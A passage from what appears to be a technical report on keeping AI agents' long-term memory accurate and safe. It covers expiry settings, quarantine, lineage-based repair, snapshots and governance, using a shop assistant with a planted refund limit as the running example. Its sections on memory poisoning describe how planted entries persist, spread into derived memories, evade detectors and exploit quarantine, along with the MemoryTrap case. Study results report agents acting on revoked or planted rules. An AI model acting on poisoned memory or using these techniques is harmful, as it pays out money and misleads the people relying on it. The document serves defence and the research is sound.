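The second term is halved because a change comes, on average, midway between two rechecks. The total is lowest when T = √(2c / nLλ). With c = $10, n = 500, L = $4 and λ = 0.5, the best interval is about 52 days. If each mistake cost $40 instead of $4, the best interval would be about 16 days.

Assuming that rules change at a constant rate is often a mistake. Many policies change on a schedule, such as at the start of a financial year or before Christmas, so a rule may be safe to rely on for months and then very likely to change in a particular week. A new rule may need several corrections early on and then stay the same for years. A new payment system could make a dozen entries wrong on the same day.

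The model also assumes that every entry was right when the assistant saved it. If only 90 percent were, and nobody has checked them since, even the shortest lifetime can't raise that share to 95 percent.

### Copilot's 28-day limit

When GitHub announced the public preview of Copilot's memory, it said that memories expired after 28 days. In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* described the same fixed limit.

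According to later documentation from GitHub, Copilot deletes an entry after 28 days if it goes unused, and the timer "may reset" whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. Adding this reset may make little practical difference, because agents could already save a useful memory again with a new date.

Requiring validation makes renewal safer because frequent use alone shouldn't keep a fact in memory after the code it cites has changed. Preferences are less protected because they depend on Copilot's judgment. GitHub doesn't explain when the timer fails to reset or why it chose 28 days.

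In the March announcement, GitHub claimed that validation meant "stale or inaccurate context is never used". Its published tests don't support such a strong claim, because they used false memories that were easy to catch.

### Settings in other products

In some products, stored entries never expire unless a developer sets them to. Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* describes a memory service with no expiry by default, and LangChain documents the same default for the memory store in LangGraph, its software for building agents. OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention* describes an experimental retention feature that is off by default, and warns that without it, memories build up indefinitely and agents may retrieve outdated ones.

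Other products come with a limit. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed a default of 30 days without use for Codex. For kagent, a platform for running agents, the *Agent Memory* documentation gives a default of 15 days.

| Product | Default limit | What restarts the clock | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 28 days without use | Successful validation and use, in at least some cases | Copilot deletes the entry |
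| Codex | 30 days without use | Use | Codex leaves the memory out when it consolidates its notes |
| kagent | 15 days | No renewal described | The memory expires |
| Memory Bank | None | An update to the memory, if the developer has set a lifetime for updates | Searches no longer return the memory, and the service deletes it |
| LangGraph store | None | Any read or write, unless the developer turns off renewal by reading | A regular sweep deletes the item |
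| OpenSearch | None | A change to the content | A daily job deletes the memory |

The event that restarts an entry's timer can matter more than the number of days it runs. By default, LangGraph restarts an item's timer whenever a search returns it, even if the model then ignores it. If a developer set a lifetime, the $500 line might never expire, because searches about refunds would keep returning it. In OpenSearch, the line would expire on schedule because nobody had changed its text. In Memory Bank, the service might update the memory when a customer mentioned the $500 limit, which would extend the memory's life.

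A limit may also take effect late. OpenSearch notes that searches can still return a memory past its limit until the daily job runs. In LangGraph, a new default lifetime applies only to items saved afterwards, so a team that sets one after finding stale entries must delete the old ones by hand.

Developers can set an expiry time for a single memory in Memory Bank or a lifetime for a single item in LangGraph, and could use either to enforce an end date they already know. By contrast, Microsoft says that turning off saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot stops the assistant from applying them but doesn't delete them.

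### Entries that expire too late

Extending an entry's life each time agents use it protects the wrong entries that can do the most damage, because those used often can cause frequent errors. Deleting entries with poor results would be better, but its success depends on how the system uses those results. *Many Steps into One* (2026) studied agents that save the result of several reasoning steps as a shortcut. After edits to the underlying facts made 156 of these shortcuts stale, rules based on simple counters left about half of them in use at the end of the test. A rule using likelihood ratios, which compare how well the evidence fits a stale shortcut and a valid one, retired them about 60 times sooner. Both approaches had the same audit results, so the difference came from how they weighed them.

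A planted entry can do harm before it expires. An outsider who plants a false refund limit can ask for a $300 refund the same day. Expiry is more useful against an entry that has to wait for a rare event. If entries expired after 28 days and an attacker planted the dormant instruction about the month-end financial report on a random day, it would still be there at the next month end about 92 percent of the time. An entry waiting for an annual event would last long enough only about 8 percent of the time.

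Planted entries don't necessarily weaken as sessions pass. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks on undefended agents succeeded 51 to 61 percent of the time with zero to eight sessions in between. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested two memory systems. One retrieved the planted entry nearly every time, regardless of the gap. In the other, the attack succeeded 75 percent of the time at the longest gap, up from 45 or 65 percent at the shortest, depending on the test condition. The paper concludes that defenders can't rely on the passing of sessions to neutralise an attack. These tests didn't include a rule that deletes entries after a set time, so they don't show that such a rule would fail.

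Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes persistence, when the agent retrieves the original planted entry, from propagation, when later sessions copy its content into new or previously harmless entries. A copy saved on day 27 would not expire for another 28 days. The system could prevent this by giving each copy the original's expiry date, but it would need to record which entry each copy came from.

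### Rules that expire too early

An assistant can ask a manager instead of acting alone when a permission expires, but it may start doing what a rule forbade once a prohibition expires. If the rule against refunds between 11 p.m. and midnight expired without anyone being notified, the first sign might be a customer receiving the same refund twice.

OpenAI's *Memories* advises Codex users to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other project documentation, not in memories alone. OpenSearch lets users pin a memory so that the daily job doesn't delete it, but pinning doesn't reset the memory's age. Unpinning an old prohibition may therefore make it eligible for deletion immediately.

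Both methods protect the prohibition, but they can also preserve one that the company has withdrawn. A review date suits a prohibition better than an expiry date. On that date, the system would ask the rule's owner to confirm or withdraw it, and the rule would stay in force in the meantime. None of the default limits in the table work this way.

Removing entries after a period without use can delete a rule that people need only once a year. Suppose a shop accepts returns without a receipt only in the first week of January. A limit of 28 days without use would remove the rule by early February, 11 months before anyone needed it again. Even 365 days, the longest period Codex allows, could fall a few days short. A recurring validity interval, such as "applies 1 to 7 January each year", would suit this rule better, with a review every December.

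Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured the harm from losing an entry that still applies. He gave models synthetic memories, some current and some outdated, and asked questions such as where a user lives. Accuracy was 18 to 23 percentage points higher when the system had correct labels and dropped the outdated memories than when it kept everything.

He then introduced errors in one direction at a time, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with keeping everything.

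| Error rate | Outdated memories wrongly kept | Current memories wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 points | +4.7 points |
| 40% | +10.7 points | −3.3 points |

Dropping current memories did more harm at both error rates. Keeping every memory but labelling the outdated ones could also lower accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini and the least reliable labels, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than with the same memories unlabelled.

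A fixed lifetime treats every entry past a certain age as outdated, so it is like an unreliable label. Vinayaka's results therefore support checking an old entry before deleting it. However, he didn't test deletion by age, and an outdated permission to send money could do far more harm than a wrong answer about where someone lives.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have varied the lifetime of stored entries and measured the effect on errors or attacks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, comparing rules for deleting records of an agent's past work. One rule deleted records the agent had rarely retrieved recently, and another deleted records it had retrieved several times with poor results. The table shows each agent's success rate, with the number of records left in memory in brackets.

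| Deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Seldom retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |

Deleting seldom-used records removed 60 to 83 percent of the memory and reduced success by at most 1.5 points, which suggests that most of those records were redundant. But each agent handled between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, so losing a record that mattered only once, such as the January returns rule, might barely change the average.

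Deleting records with poor results improved all three agents, but the researchers judged those results against the correct answers, which a system in use usually doesn't have. When a language model judged them instead, the same rule lowered success from 37.0 to 34.0 percent in driving and from 60.7 to 53.1 percent in detecting network attacks, though it raised success slightly on hospital records.

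*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) tested a memory system against an attack, using 1,118 entries, 409 of them planted. All the planted entries remained available to the agent when the researchers turned off the steps that fold away and suppress low-priority memories, but almost none did when those steps were on. This shows that retiring entries can limit an attack, though the test didn't compare different lifetimes for entries.

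Sunil and colleagues also used trust scores that fell as entries aged, but their run with GPT-4o-mini couldn't test this because the memory stayed empty.

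## Quarantine, removal and recovery

An entry can do a lot of harm before it expires, so the shop needs a way to immediately stop its assistant from using a suspicious entry. *Quarantine* means holding an entry where people can inspect it but it can't influence the AI system. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines quarantined memories as those a system keeps for auditing but excludes from retrieval and execution.

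Deletion stops the assistant from using an entry, but it destroys evidence of where the entry came from. Expiry takes effect on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A warning label leaves the entry in the model's input and relies on the model to discount it.

### The states of an entry

The five states below combine ones that existing systems use separately.

| State | Can the model receive the entry? | How an entry enters this state | How it leaves |
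|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | No | The assistant or a person asks to save it | A reviewer approves or rejects it |
| Active | Yes | A reviewer approves or releases it | Someone suspects it, a newer entry replaces it, or it expires |
| Quarantined | No | An alarm, a complaint or a link to another suspect entry | Its owner releases, retires or deletes it |
| Retired | Only as history | A newer entry replaces it, or it expires | Its owner renews or deletes it |
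| Deleted | No | Its owner decides to erase it, or the law requires it | Restoring a backup may bring it back by mistake |

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations that includes a "proposed" state for entries awaiting approval. Searches do not return these entries until a reviewer decides on them, and the system logs the reviewer's identity. The approval step is off by default.

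It makes sense to let many people and programs quarantine an entry but very few release it. For the refund limit, the refunds team should check the current policy document and then decide whether to release the entry. The assistant shouldn't make that decision, because the text that misled it once could mislead it again.

### Why a mark in the database is not enough

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested what happens when a memory system marks a rule as revoked but keeps it. The researchers gave each system a revoked policy that allowed something harmful and a current policy that prohibited it. With its default settings, Graphiti returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first every time. Another system, mem0, did the same only after the researchers changed a setting.

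Nine models then chose what to do in nine scenarios. The table shows how often they took the harmful action in 1,620 trials with each defence.

| Defence | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Removing revoked entries before the model sees them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the mark stayed in the database, so the model couldn't tell which policy was revoked. A label that the model can read may work better. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, reports that in tests at the company Arcade.dev, warning the model that stored text came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8 to 33.3 percent. Correct authority labels also worked well in tests by Zhan and colleagues. Even so, a label's success depends on the model, whereas withholding an entry prevents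 the model from following it.

*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) separately measures how often planted entries reach a model's prompt and how many remain in the store. Successful quarantine stops all planted entries from reaching the prompt but doesn't remove any from the store.

A looser approach lets the model read a doubtful entry but limits what it can do as a result. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that blocks sensitive actions whose justification traces back to untrusted memory. The shop's assistant could then mention the doubtful refund limit to a manager but couldn't use it to pay anyone.

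### Containing the planted refund rule

Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds over $100, but three weeks ago the assistant saved an outsider's claim that the threshold is $500. A manager has just noticed a $300 refund that nobody approved.

The shop should first quarantine the entry and end any sessions that have already loaded it, since the text would otherwise remain in their context. Other copies may exist, so the payment system should also require a manager's approval for every refund above $100 until the investigation is over. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining an entry and recording its lineage before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't erase the evidence.

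The shop then needs to find the source. If the saved entry includes a link to the forum post, the shop can block that page. Otherwise, the assistant may read it and save the claim again. If the false limit came from a retrieval index, the investigation can start from the wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button that sends the user's question and the wrong answer to a program that looks for the passages responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to the exact characters within a passage and leaves removal as a separate decision. Finding the exact text would help if someone had added one false sentence to an otherwise correct refund policy.

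Knowing the source also helps the shop find other planted entries. Munirathinam put 30 such entries into a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Each method's score is the harmonic mean of the share of planted entries removed and the share of useful memory kept, multiplied by a measure of how well the removal lasts. Doing nothing and deleting everything therefore both score zero. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while programs that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036. Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the memory format that records the sources, so an independent test would be more convincing.

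No automatic method could remove a false instruction embedded in a valid entry from a trusted source without harming the rest of the memory. If the false limit appears in the same note as the manager's instruction to handle refunds quickly, deleting the note removes both. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines such entries so that a person can separate the false content from the valid content.

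### Removing what came from the entry

*Lineage* is the chain from an entry to the summaries, rules and other entries derived from it. If the assistant recorded these links, a program can follow them from the planted limit, as PACMI does when a limit changes. The program might find both the note on shoe refunds and a refund skill that skips the approval step.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws all of these descendants before repairing any of them. It then rebuilds what it can from unaffected sources and checks each entry before returning it to use. In tests on six existing memory systems, 69.8 to 94.3 percent of the affected entries remained available after someone deleted, corrected or replaced the original. MEMOREPAIR left none available, but its design guarantees this when the lineage records are complete, as they were in the tests.

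Restoring useful entries was harder. After a deletion, MEMOREPAIR restored 22.4 percent of the derived entries it had a method for repairing on one benchmark and 5.1 percent on the other. After a correction, which supplies a replacement for the original, it restored 45.1 and 33.1 percent. The shop's assistant might therefore have to work without many of its notes for some time.

Lineage can also link a source to too many memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on LinEra, a system that treats everything in a model's context while it writes a summary as a source of that summary. Forgetting 1 percent of the conversation erased 73.0 percent of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8 percent when each covered four turns. Summaries that cover fewer turns make it possible to remove the outsider's claim without losing everything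 else from the same day.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid unnecessary losses by checking whether a derived entry has other support. The note about shoe refunds could still be right if sales records show that most shoes cost less than $100. But their check accepts a single unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of the entry.

The researchers tested this approach on 150 simulated failures in shopping, travel and customer support, with the faulty memories already identified for every repair method. A case counted as recovered if the agent gave the right answer after the repair. They also repeated the user's last request in a new session with the repaired memory, to see whether the recovery lasted.

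| Repair method | Cases recovered | Recovered cases that failed again | Harmless memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Reset the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Follow the lineage and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Follow the lineage and rerun every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

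Rerunning every step made recoveries last longer than rerunning selected steps, but it needed about four times as many language model calls. Stale entries were especially persistent when only selected steps were rerun, and 78.1 percent of the recovered cases involving them failed again.

The main tests hardly involved quarantine. The method found other support for 141 of the 143 derived memories that might have been affected, and it quarantined none. Researchers have recommended quarantine more than they have tested it. *Always-On Agents* also found no published targets for how quickly a memory system should recover, and no long-term case study of a memory system in use.

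### When nobody recorded the lineage

Without lineage records, the shop has to work out which entries were derived from the planted one. It can review everything the assistant saved after the planted entry arrived, starting with entries about refunds, approvals or the number 500. A text search can miss reworded copies.

Another option is to remove suspect memories one at a time and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes. *MemAudit* (2026) combines this test with a search for unusual entries, then ranks memories for removal. It reports substantially fewer successful attacks on two types of agent. An adapted version did much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests, removing only 31.1 percent of the faulty memories despite receiving information that the other methods didn't have.

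Removing entries one at a time can also miss duplicates, and the assistant may then follow a remaining copy. If the shop can't tell which entries are affected, it is safer to quarantine all the refund notes the assistant has saved since the attack and rebuild them from the policy document. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that even a search that appears complete covers only the descendants someone has found.

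Repairing the memory doesn't reverse refunds that have already been paid. The shop has to search its payment records for unapproved refunds between $100 and $500 made since the planted entry arrived, then decide what to do about each one. It should also mark these payments as mistakes, so that nobody later takes them as evidence that the limit is $500.

### Restoring an earlier version

If the damage is widespread, the shop can restore a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole memory saved before the attack. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a snapshot whenever the memory changes. They let agents read complete conversations, then asked questions that the agents should answer as if the later parts had never happened.

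With a restored snapshot, three small models scored 31.3 to 38.5 percent on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. When the models received the whole history and an instruction to ignore the later parts, they scored 13.5 to 20.6 percent. This is further evidence that removing text works better than instructing a model to ignore it.

ChronoMem also lets users describe the version they want, as in "go back to before the Paris trip", but it chose the right version only 20.5 percent of the time on the same benchmark. The shop should therefore select a snapshot by its date or identification number. It should also confirm that the false limit isn't in the snapshot, because even an older one may contain an entry that had been dormant for months.

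Restoring a snapshot also undoes good changes. If the refunds team has corrected another rule since the snapshot, someone has to add that correction again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes that restoring a memory must preserve any deletions and withdrawals of permission made since the snapshot. Otherwise, a customer's address could reappear after the customer asked the shop to erase it. ChronoMem discards later versions when it restores an earlier one, so the shop should copy them first.

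Existing tools may restore less than the shop expects. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session but doesn't restore information shared across a user's sessions or data in outside systems. Google's managed memory service can restore earlier versions of individual memories, but the shop would have to restore each affected entry separately.

Even deleting a single entry can fail. Munirathinam found that the public interface of the memory system Cognee doesn't provide the ID needed to delete a single record, so his program's deletion requests had no effect. After deleting an entry, the shop should search for it, including in summaries and in any second index built from the first.

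### Damage outside the memory store

In the MemoryTrap demonstration, deleting the poisoned memory files would not have been enough, because the attack also changed a settings file. According to Cisco, the installation script also changed the user's command-line configuration so that starting Claude Code always turned memory back on. A user who cleaned the memory files and turned memory off could still have been exposed.

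In OWASP's article on the attack, Habler describes memory, settings and automatically run scripts as parts of an agent's trusted operating environment. Recovery should cover everything the attacker's program had permission to change. That means removing the program and restoring the settings from a trusted copy before the agent runs again, or rebuilding the whole environment if nobody can tell what changed.

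### Testing the repair

Gao and colleagues tested recovery by deleting a planted entry from the store, then rerunning both the search and the model. Repeating the search matters because it may return another planted entry in place of the deleted one. The shop should ask for a $300 refund in several new sessions, with different wording each time, and confirm that the assistant always requests approval. It should also test a $50 refund, which the assistant should still pay without approval, and repeat the tests later in case an entry takes effect only on a particular date.

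*MemSecBench* tested whether agents could remove planted false memories while keeping the memories they needed. The researchers asked each agent to clean up its memory without saying what was wrong. On average across 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3 percent of cases, kept every memory they needed in 62.5 percent, and did both in 56.1 percent.

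The result depended heavily on the agent software. With the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same memory system, A-MEM, the OpenClaw agent made a complete repair in 93.3 percent of cases and the Hermes agent in 24.0 percent. A shop can't assume that a cleanup method that worked on another assistant will work on its own.

### False alarms and attacks on the quarantine

Rules that resemble attacks are the most likely to be quarantined by mistake. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a detector that initially flagged all 24 harmless memories worded as instructions. After a change, it flagged only four, including checklists with lines such as "archive chat logs weekly". But it caught only one of five false claims that contained no instructions. The same detector might therefore have quarantined a useful rule and let the false refund limit through.

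Another detector looked at what agents did instead of what their memories contained. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that the detector flagged every harmless session in which an agent looked something up in memory and then sent an email, which is ordinary work for an assistant.

A mistaken quarantine can be dangerous. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* describes an early version of a filter that guessed which of two conflicting policies was newer. On a system without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to 100 percent. The final version keeps both policies and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is newer. For refunds, the shop could also pause the payment.

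The same precaution applies to quarantining a prohibition. If the shop quarantines its rule against refunds between 11 p.m. and midnight, it should block refunds during that hour until someone has reviewed the rule.

Even a fairly accurate detector can create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose the assistant saves 1,000 entries a day, five of them planted, and the detector flags 90 percent of the planted entries and 5 percent of the others. Reviewers would receive about 54 entries a day, of which only four or five would be planted. At three minutes each, the reviews would take nearly three hours. The memorywire software can reduce this work by automatically approving types of entry that a reviewer has consistently approved, but an attacker could imitate those types.

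An attacker could also use the quarantine to disable a valid rule. If the system quarantined both sides of every contradiction, an outsider could disable the $100 limit by planting a $500 one. The shop can prevent this by quarantining only the new entry when the existing one has a verified owner, and by asking that owner to resolve the conflict. The payment system should enforce the $100 limit separately, so that no payment can exceed it while the assistant's memory is in dispute.

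## Managing memory and indexes as operational data

A shop that can quarantine a suspicious refund rule within minutes still needs to know who may release it, which policy it should match and when someone last checked it against that policy. *Operational data* is data that a running system's actions depend on, so an organisation gives it owners, change control and monitoring. In the Help Net Security interview, Habler recommends treating memory files and retrieval indexes this way, governing them as strictly as secrets, identities and essential system configuration.

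He wants companies to track where each entry came from, set expiry dates and require explicit authorisation. He also recommends keeping system instructions separate from user input and scanning memories when one agent passes them to another, because the second agent inherits any faults in the first's memory. He offers no tests of these measures.

A stored refund rule needs some of the controls that companies use for credentials and some that they use for configuration files. An administrator issues a credential to a named holder, limits its access, and can revoke it at once. Engineers keep every version of a configuration file, review changes before they take effect, and can restore an earlier version. Unlike a password, though, a refund rule is safer if many employees can read it, because any of them might notice that it is wrong.

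### A record for the refund rule

Habler doesn't specify a format. The example record below applies his recommendations to the rule "Refunds up to $100 need no approval" and adds fields for the owner, scope, last check and version.

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of refunds | A doubtful rule staying in force because nobody knows whom to ask |
| Source | Refund policy, version 7, section 4 | A claim from a web forum passing as company policy |
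| Scope | Shop orders only | The assistant applying the limit to a wholesale order |
| Validity interval | From 1 September 2026, until replaced | The assistant judging an August refund by September's limit |
| Approver | Finance director | Someone who can write to memory also deciding what the shop pays |
| Last check | 1 October 2026, against policy version 7; next due 1 November | Age passing for accuracy |
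| Version | 3, replacing version 2 ($500) | The old limit returning unnoticed, or nobody knowing which rule governed a past payment |

Before the assistant pays an $80 refund without a manager, ordinary software can confirm that the order is within scope, that version 3 is current, that the finance director approved it and that its next check isn't overdue. If any test fails, the software sends the request to a manager. A $500 limit added by an outsider would have no approver, so it couldn't authorise a payment. An outdated $500 limit could still authorise payments until the next check, so the interval between checks determines how long the mistake can last.

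The software also has to fill in the owner and approver from employees' logins. If the assistant writes those fields, an outsider can plant the line "approved by the finance director", and the record will make the false limit look more reliable.

Naming a job instead of a person keeps the owner field correct when someone leaves. Recording which policy version the checker used makes it harder to mark an entry as checked without opening the document. But if the finance director approves a limit of $1,000 by mistake, the record will repeat the wrong number.

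The shop can separate system instructions from user data by keeping these records in a data store that only its staff can change. Customers' preferences would go in another data store, where they could affect the tone of a reply but not authorise a refund. Some notes combine a manager's instruction with a customer's claim, and the assistant would have to save those as two entries.

### What the OWASP entry recommends

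In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks compiled with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The entry on memory and context poisoning, ASI06, has nine guidelines. Velida quotes them in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* and compares them with his own project, a health-tracking assistant called Biotrackr.

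ASI06 concerns attacks, so the right-hand column below shows what effect each guideline would have on a limit that was correct when the shop saved it but is now out of date.

| Subject | Recommendation | Effect on an outdated $500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic protection | Encrypt stored data and give each account only the access it needs | None |
| Content | Scan new memories and model outputs before saving them | None, because the limit was correct when saved |
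| Separation | Keep users' sessions and different subjects apart | Restricts where the limit can spread |
| Access and retention | Use authenticated, curated sources and keep sensitive data for less time | May delete it, if the retention period is short |
| Provenance | Record sources and look for suspicious updates | Shows which policy to compare it with |
| The agent's own output | Don't automatically save it as trusted memory | Stops the agent from adding copies |
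| Resilience | Test attacks, keep snapshots and versions, and have people review high-risk actions | A reviewer may notice it |
| Expiry | Expire unverified memories | Removes it only if nobody has verified it |
| Retrieval | Require two factors for high-impact memories, such as a provenance score and a human-verified tag | May favour it, because someone verified it |

The last two guidelines show the main gap. A person could have verified the $500 limit two years ago, and a tag without a date would still mark it as verified.

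Code that Velida suggests for Biotrackr has this problem. It multiplies each message's trust score by e^(−0.01d), where d is the message's age in days, and drops messages that score below 0.5. A message that starts with full trust would therefore drop out after about 69 days, unless a person had verified it. Verified messages would stay however old they were.

A second function is meant to protect high-impact memories. It requires a trust score of at least 0.7, plus either human verification or an age of less than 24 hours. Since new messages start with full trust by default, a planted message could pass in its first 24 hours. Velida presents the code as a possible improvement to a personal project and hasn't put it into use, but it shows how easily a trust system can give the wrong entries high scores. Dating each verification and letting it expire would fix the first problem, and removing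 the exception for new messages would fix the second.

Biotrackr's existing design has a simpler protection, which is to save the assistant's answers and the names of the tools it used, but not the raw results. The assistant therefore fetches current health data when the user returns to an old conversation. A shop could likewise have its assistant look up the refund limit each time instead of remembering it. The assistant's old answers can still carry a mistake forward, and Biotrackr keeps conversations indefinitely, which Velida identifies as his biggest gap. He suggests deleting them after 90 days.

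### Which guidance is binding

OWASP's list is voluntary, as is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as an adversary manipulating an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently, for example by getting the model to add instructions to its memory. This definition doesn't cover a rule that was written in good faith but has gone out of date.

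ATLAS also lists a defence, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, in which developers can require external authentication and validation for memory updates and check the meaning of retrieved memories before an agent acts on them. That check could catch a stale limit if it compared the limit with current policy. Another ATLAS defence, also in PromptRiskDB, is to record where a dataset came from and every modification to it. For a stale entry, that record may show only that nobody has changed it for two years.

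AWS advises customers to validate everything that enters memory, including tool outputs, messages between agents and consolidation results, as well as input from the public interface. This addresses planted text. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging memories that people no longer need. This recommendation is meant to prevent leaks and the unintended reuse of old material, but following it would also remove some outdated entries.

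SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, is mandatory for federal information systems and optional for most other organisations. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) applies 33 of those controls to AI agents, including change control, baseline configurations, event logging and incident handling. The mapping is a community project, not a NIST requirement, so even a federal agency would have to decide whether a saved memory counts as configuration. Change control would also begin only when someone proposed a change, so if the refunds team lowered its limit and nobody mentioned the assistant, the process would not prompt a review of the assistant's memory.

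The EU's General Data Protection Regulation legally requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This requirement covers a customer's delivery address in a memory store, but not a refund limit, because a refund limit isn't personal data.

### Owners and versions for instruction files

Most teams already manage instruction files partly this way, by keeping them in the same version-control system as their code. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that the files evolve like configuration code. A team can also require a named person to approve changes to a particular file.

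*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review that draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, proposes a versioned design for memory. One program adds each observation to a permanent record that nobody rewrites. A second program reads the record and produces the memories that agents use, each labelled with its source and the version of the program that extracted it. If a summary of the refund policy left out the words "shop orders only", the team could correct the program and rebuild the summary from the original, which would be impossible if the system had overwritten its notes.

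Jarmak also distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that can stop the work. Teams can easily end up with the first kind for instruction files. A coding agent loads CLAUDE.md from the developer's working directory, so it may follow a new line long before a colleague reviews the change. For the review to block a change, the team would have to make agents load only the approved version.

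There is little evidence that these practices reduce errors. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined two projects that had added a rule to their instruction files to indent code by four spaces. In the project using Claude Code, the share of relevant lines in AI-written commits that broke the rule fell from 60.8 percent before the addition to 11.0 percent afterwards. In the project using GitHub Copilot, it fell from 20.2 to 7.6 percent. The researchers caution that two cases can't establish causation. If the rule did cause the drop, a written instruction can strongly influence an agent, which makes correct instructions more useful and wrong ones more harmful. The comparison doesn't show whether assigning an owner or reviewing the file would keep the instructions correct.

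Version control isn't enough to keep instruction files current. Nearly three-quarters of the AI configuration files in the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had never changed after their first commit. An owner who only approves changes would have no prompt to reread those files, so the owner needs a set date to reread each one even if nobody has proposed an edit.

The evidence is better for some individual fields in the refund record. Large models applied a stated end date well, labels showing an entry's authority greatly reduced unauthorised actions, and records of where entries came from helped a recovery tool remove planted ones. But those experiments supplied accurate labels and did not measure how well employees would maintain them over several years.

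### The dispute over MemoryTrap

In the MemoryTrap demonstration, the user approved a software installation, and a script then rewrote Claude Code's memory files. Ownership is harder to assign here because the user, the package's author and the agent's maker each contributed to the result.

According to Cisco, the source for both sides of the exchange, Anthropic considers the machine's user fully trusted. In Anthropic's view, scripts running as that user can therefore change settings and memories by design, and users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Cisco puts more weight on the authority the altered files had once they were in Claude Code's system prompt.

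Anthropic's argument about access is strong because a script with the user's permissions can already read private files, alter source code and change how programs start. MemoryTrap's script did change the user's shell configuration. Locking the memory files would leave all of those targets open, and signing them would achieve little if the key were on the same machine, where the script could use it too. Cisco acknowledges that the installation script in its method was a known route for attacks. Users may also want their own scripts to edit memories.

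Cisco's argument is stronger on consequences. The user agreed to install packages for one project, at the agent's suggestion, and had no reason to think that this would change the agent's instructions in every other project. In OWASP's article, Habler stresses that this sequence looked ordinary. Expecting users to vet packages is also asking a lot, because one package can bring in hundreds of others that they never chose. The planted text was in plain English, so a scanner built to find malicious code might ignore it. The insecure code it recommended could also reach colleagues who had never installed the package. Anthropic, not the user, controlled how much authority the memory files received. It removed them from the system prompt, which Habler calls the right fix for that route.

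Jarmak recommends holding people responsible only for what they control. By that standard, users should be responsible for what they choose to install, and Anthropic for how much one altered file can do. The two positions are compatible up to this point and differ only on how much care users can realistically take.

Anthropic's principle also depends on one person owning the machine and the memory and bearing the consequences. That isn't true of the shop's assistant, where a customer could add an entry on a subject the refunds team is responsible for, and the company would lose the money. The shop therefore can't treat whoever is using the assistant as fully trusted.

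### Too many memories to review

Full records suit a few dozen business rules, but an assistant may save thousands of memories without being asked. If it saves 1,000 a day and a person takes three minutes to review each one, the reviews will take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people.

Software can screen entries much faster. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source program that sits between an agent and its memory store and inspects everything the agent reads or writes. The program compares protected entries with stored fingerprints to detect tampering, and searches for signs of prompt injection. Neither check would catch an outdated refund limit. A planted limit could also get through if an attacker worded it as a polite statement. Most such statements got through in the tests by Torres and colleagues.

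Reviewing fewer entries is more promising. If only 20 of the 1,000 could affect a payment, a person could check them in an hour. But those 20 are hard to find, since an attacker will try to make a planted entry look trivial. The shop can control the payment itself instead of relying on finding them. If the payment system accepts a refund limit only from an approved record, no unreviewed note the assistant saves can authorise a $300 refund.

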